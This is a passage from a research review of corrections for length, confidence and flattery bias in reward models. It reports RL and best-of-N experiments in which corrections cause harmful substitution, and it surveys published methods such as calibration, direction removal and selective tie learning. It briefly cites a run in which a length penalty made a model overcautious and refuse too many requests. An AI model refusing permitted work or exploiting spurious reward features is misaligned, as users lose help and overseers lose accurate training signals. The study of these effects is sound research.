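Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting models from different families, using best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the penalty for drift.

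### A length penalty and its side effects

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds. They tested the trained models on TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

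| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at the highest penalty setting as harmful substitution, treating accuracy on TriviaQA as the true reward and confidence as the spurious feature. The model's tendency to abandon a right answer when a user objected did not change significantly.

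The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04. It isn't clear whether the shift in training pressure toward confidence caused the loss of accuracy, and the experiment didn't test whether the reward model gave more credit for confidence in the trained models' answers. The researchers suggest checking this with a regression that holds length fixed.

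The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, entirely below the 0.53 to 0.58 found without a penalty. The experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite a run by Miao and colleagues with the same kind of penalty, in which the model became overcautious and refused too many requests. That is consistent with the side effect depending on the model and the reward, but nobody compared those refusals with refusals in a run without the penalty.

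### Published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length. The first, Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, subtracts a smooth curve of reward against length. The second takes the method that Fein and colleagues used on hedged wording and applies it to the direction that separates verbose from concise answers to the same question.

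A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best one, once before correction and once after. On prompts from AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In the table, a win rate above 50% means the correction led to better choices, according to AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure.

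| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | Correlation after calibration | Correlation after removing the direction | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
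| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made the choices significantly worse for two reward models and better for two others. On GSM8K math problems, it reduced the accuracy of the AllenAI model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction worked better overall, but for the AllenAI model it reduced the within-prompt correlation almost to zero and produced the worst win rate in the table. So even a correlation measured on the right comparisons doesn't show whether a correction has helped.

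Most of these effects are small, and the length-controlled win rate is an imperfect standard. The researchers used the same calibration setting for every reward model, as the calibration's developers had, and didn't try weaker versions. Three of the researchers helped to develop the competing method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

They then surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases in preference training. None reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test above. Twelve found that the trained or selected answers improved but didn't report changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure true reward on such answers. Many of these corrections may have worked, but the reported results don't rule out side effects. For example,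 none of the papers measured confidence in the answers that resulted from training.

### Length as a partly relevant feature

Lamparth and colleagues accept that length is partly legitimate. In their causal reading, length has a direct link to true reward because longer answers can be more comprehensive. It also has indirect links through hedging, flattery and models' wordiness when their uncertainty is high. In the running example, comprehensiveness is instead part of an indirect link, which runs through the needed points an answer covers. The treatments differ because Lamparth and colleagues don't include coverage in their list of features.

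Because of the direct link, Lamparth and colleagues' classification generally labels length relevant, and their test for substitution ignores changes in relevant features. Suppose a correction for flattery made a model pad its answers. If true reward still rose and nothing else changed, the result would count as a clean success. They acknowledge that the classification therefore under-reports substitution. When a developer sets out to remove length bias, however, they treat the developer as having declared length spurious, so the same feature can have either label depending on which correction is being tested.

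Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection: treating a partly relevant feature as spurious, and subtracting too much of a feature that really is spurious. To tell which has happened, they propose training a model at each of several correction strengths between zero and full. If some partial correction gives a higher true reward than no correction, the full correction was merely too strong. If none does, the correction removed something informative.

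This test can mislead if the correction changes the spread of the scores, as the running example shows. Judge 2 scores answers by C + 0.5L, using an exact count. Subtracting half of its average length trend gives C − 0.25L, which is exactly half of true quality and so ranks every pair correctly. But the corrected scores vary less, so with the same penalty, training moves the model less from its starting point. For the starting model that adds points as it writes more, training improves quality by 26% less than with the uncorrected judge, and every other partial correction also does worse than no correction. A developer relying on the test would wrongly conclude that the correction had removed useful information. If the developer first rescales the corrected scores to their original spread, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend elsewhere, the half correction improves quality by 6% more than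 the uncorrected judge.

Under a definition based on causal routes, the developer would remove the forbidden routes and keep the proper penalty for the reader's time, rather than setting reliance on length to zero. For the judge with the unreliable count, the most accurate such score is (4/3)C′ − 0.5L. With the same amount of training as in the first table, this score improves quality by 0.38 for the model that adds points and 0.30 for the one that pads. The corresponding gains were 0.41 and 0.23 with the length bonus, and 0.28 and 0.29 with the whole trend removed. The path-based correction therefore improves quality almost as much as the length bonus when length is good evidence, and more than either of the other rewards when it isn't.

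With such a definition, a test for substitution could also count extra padding as a side effect without counting extra coverage. Lamparth and colleagues note that a causal correction would target the controlled direct effect of a feature. Preference data alone isn't enough to estimate this effect for length, so a developer would have to edit answers and measure how their quality changes.

### Definitions behind two other corrections

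Fein and colleagues explicitly aim for rewards that don't depend on length when the correctness of the answer is fixed. Rewards may still be related to length overall. This is invariance under content-preserving edits, with correctness as the quality standard.

Lamparth and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, giving each problem a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a verbose right answer, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. An unbiased reward model should choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or verbose. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, chose the right answer at close to chance when it was concise but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse with the verbose version and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference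 for length, and Lamparth and colleagues think this probably overcorrected. Removing the verbosity direction narrowed the gaps in accuracy between concise and verbose answers without making the models less accurate on concise ones.

If the reader's time also counts, an uncertain judge should choose a verbose right answer slightly less often than a concise right answer. But as long as correctness is worth much more than the time saved, the judge should not clearly prefer a wrong answer to a verbose right one.

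Fein and colleagues also found that removing a single direction did little to reduce bias toward flattery or toward particular models' writing styles. They suggest that these biases are entangled with real quality and with each other, so correcting for one feature tends to shift the bias elsewhere.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) change the training data instead. They divide the features of an answer into core features, which determine people's preferences, and spurious ones, which only correlate with them. Any influence of a spurious feature is therefore bias. A tie is a pair of answers with the same core features and different spurious ones. During training, each answer in a tie is equally likely to be labeled the winner, which pushes the model towards indifference between them. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent, so the researchers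 pick the ties where the model's implicit rewards for the two answers differ most.

In one task, a small Llama model recommended hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a random element determined which hotel was better, while seven other details, such as the building's age, correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers reversed that correlation in the test data. Test accuracy was 30.5% without ties, 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random and 92.1% with 500 chosen by the method. In a second task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emoji in the training data and fewer in the test data. Test accuracy was 59.3% with ties chosen at random and 68.4% with ties chosen by the method.

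Giving up evidence also reduced accuracy in the emoji task. On data where emoji still indicated the safer answer, accuracy fell from 96.1% without ties to 92.6% with all 2,000. Moya and colleagues also tried adding ties after training a model on the preferences. With all the ties, its accuracy on data where emoji were uninformative rose from 71.1% to 81.7%, but its rewards became more sensitive, on average, to removing emoji. Better accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped using an attribute.

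The researchers know which features are spurious because they designed the tasks. They acknowledge that natural preference data would require edits that preserve quality. An answer and its padded version aren't tied in quality if the reader's time matters. Under the standard 2C − 0.5L, a developer could instead pair a 200-word answer with a 600-word answer that covers one more needed point. These have equal quality, and a reward that depends only on C and L gives them equal scores only if its penalty for a hundred words is a quarter of its credit for a needed point. Training on such ties would teach the proper trade-off rather than indifference to length. Moya and colleagues' theory doesn't cover them, because the two answers differ in a core feature, and they leave that extension to future work.
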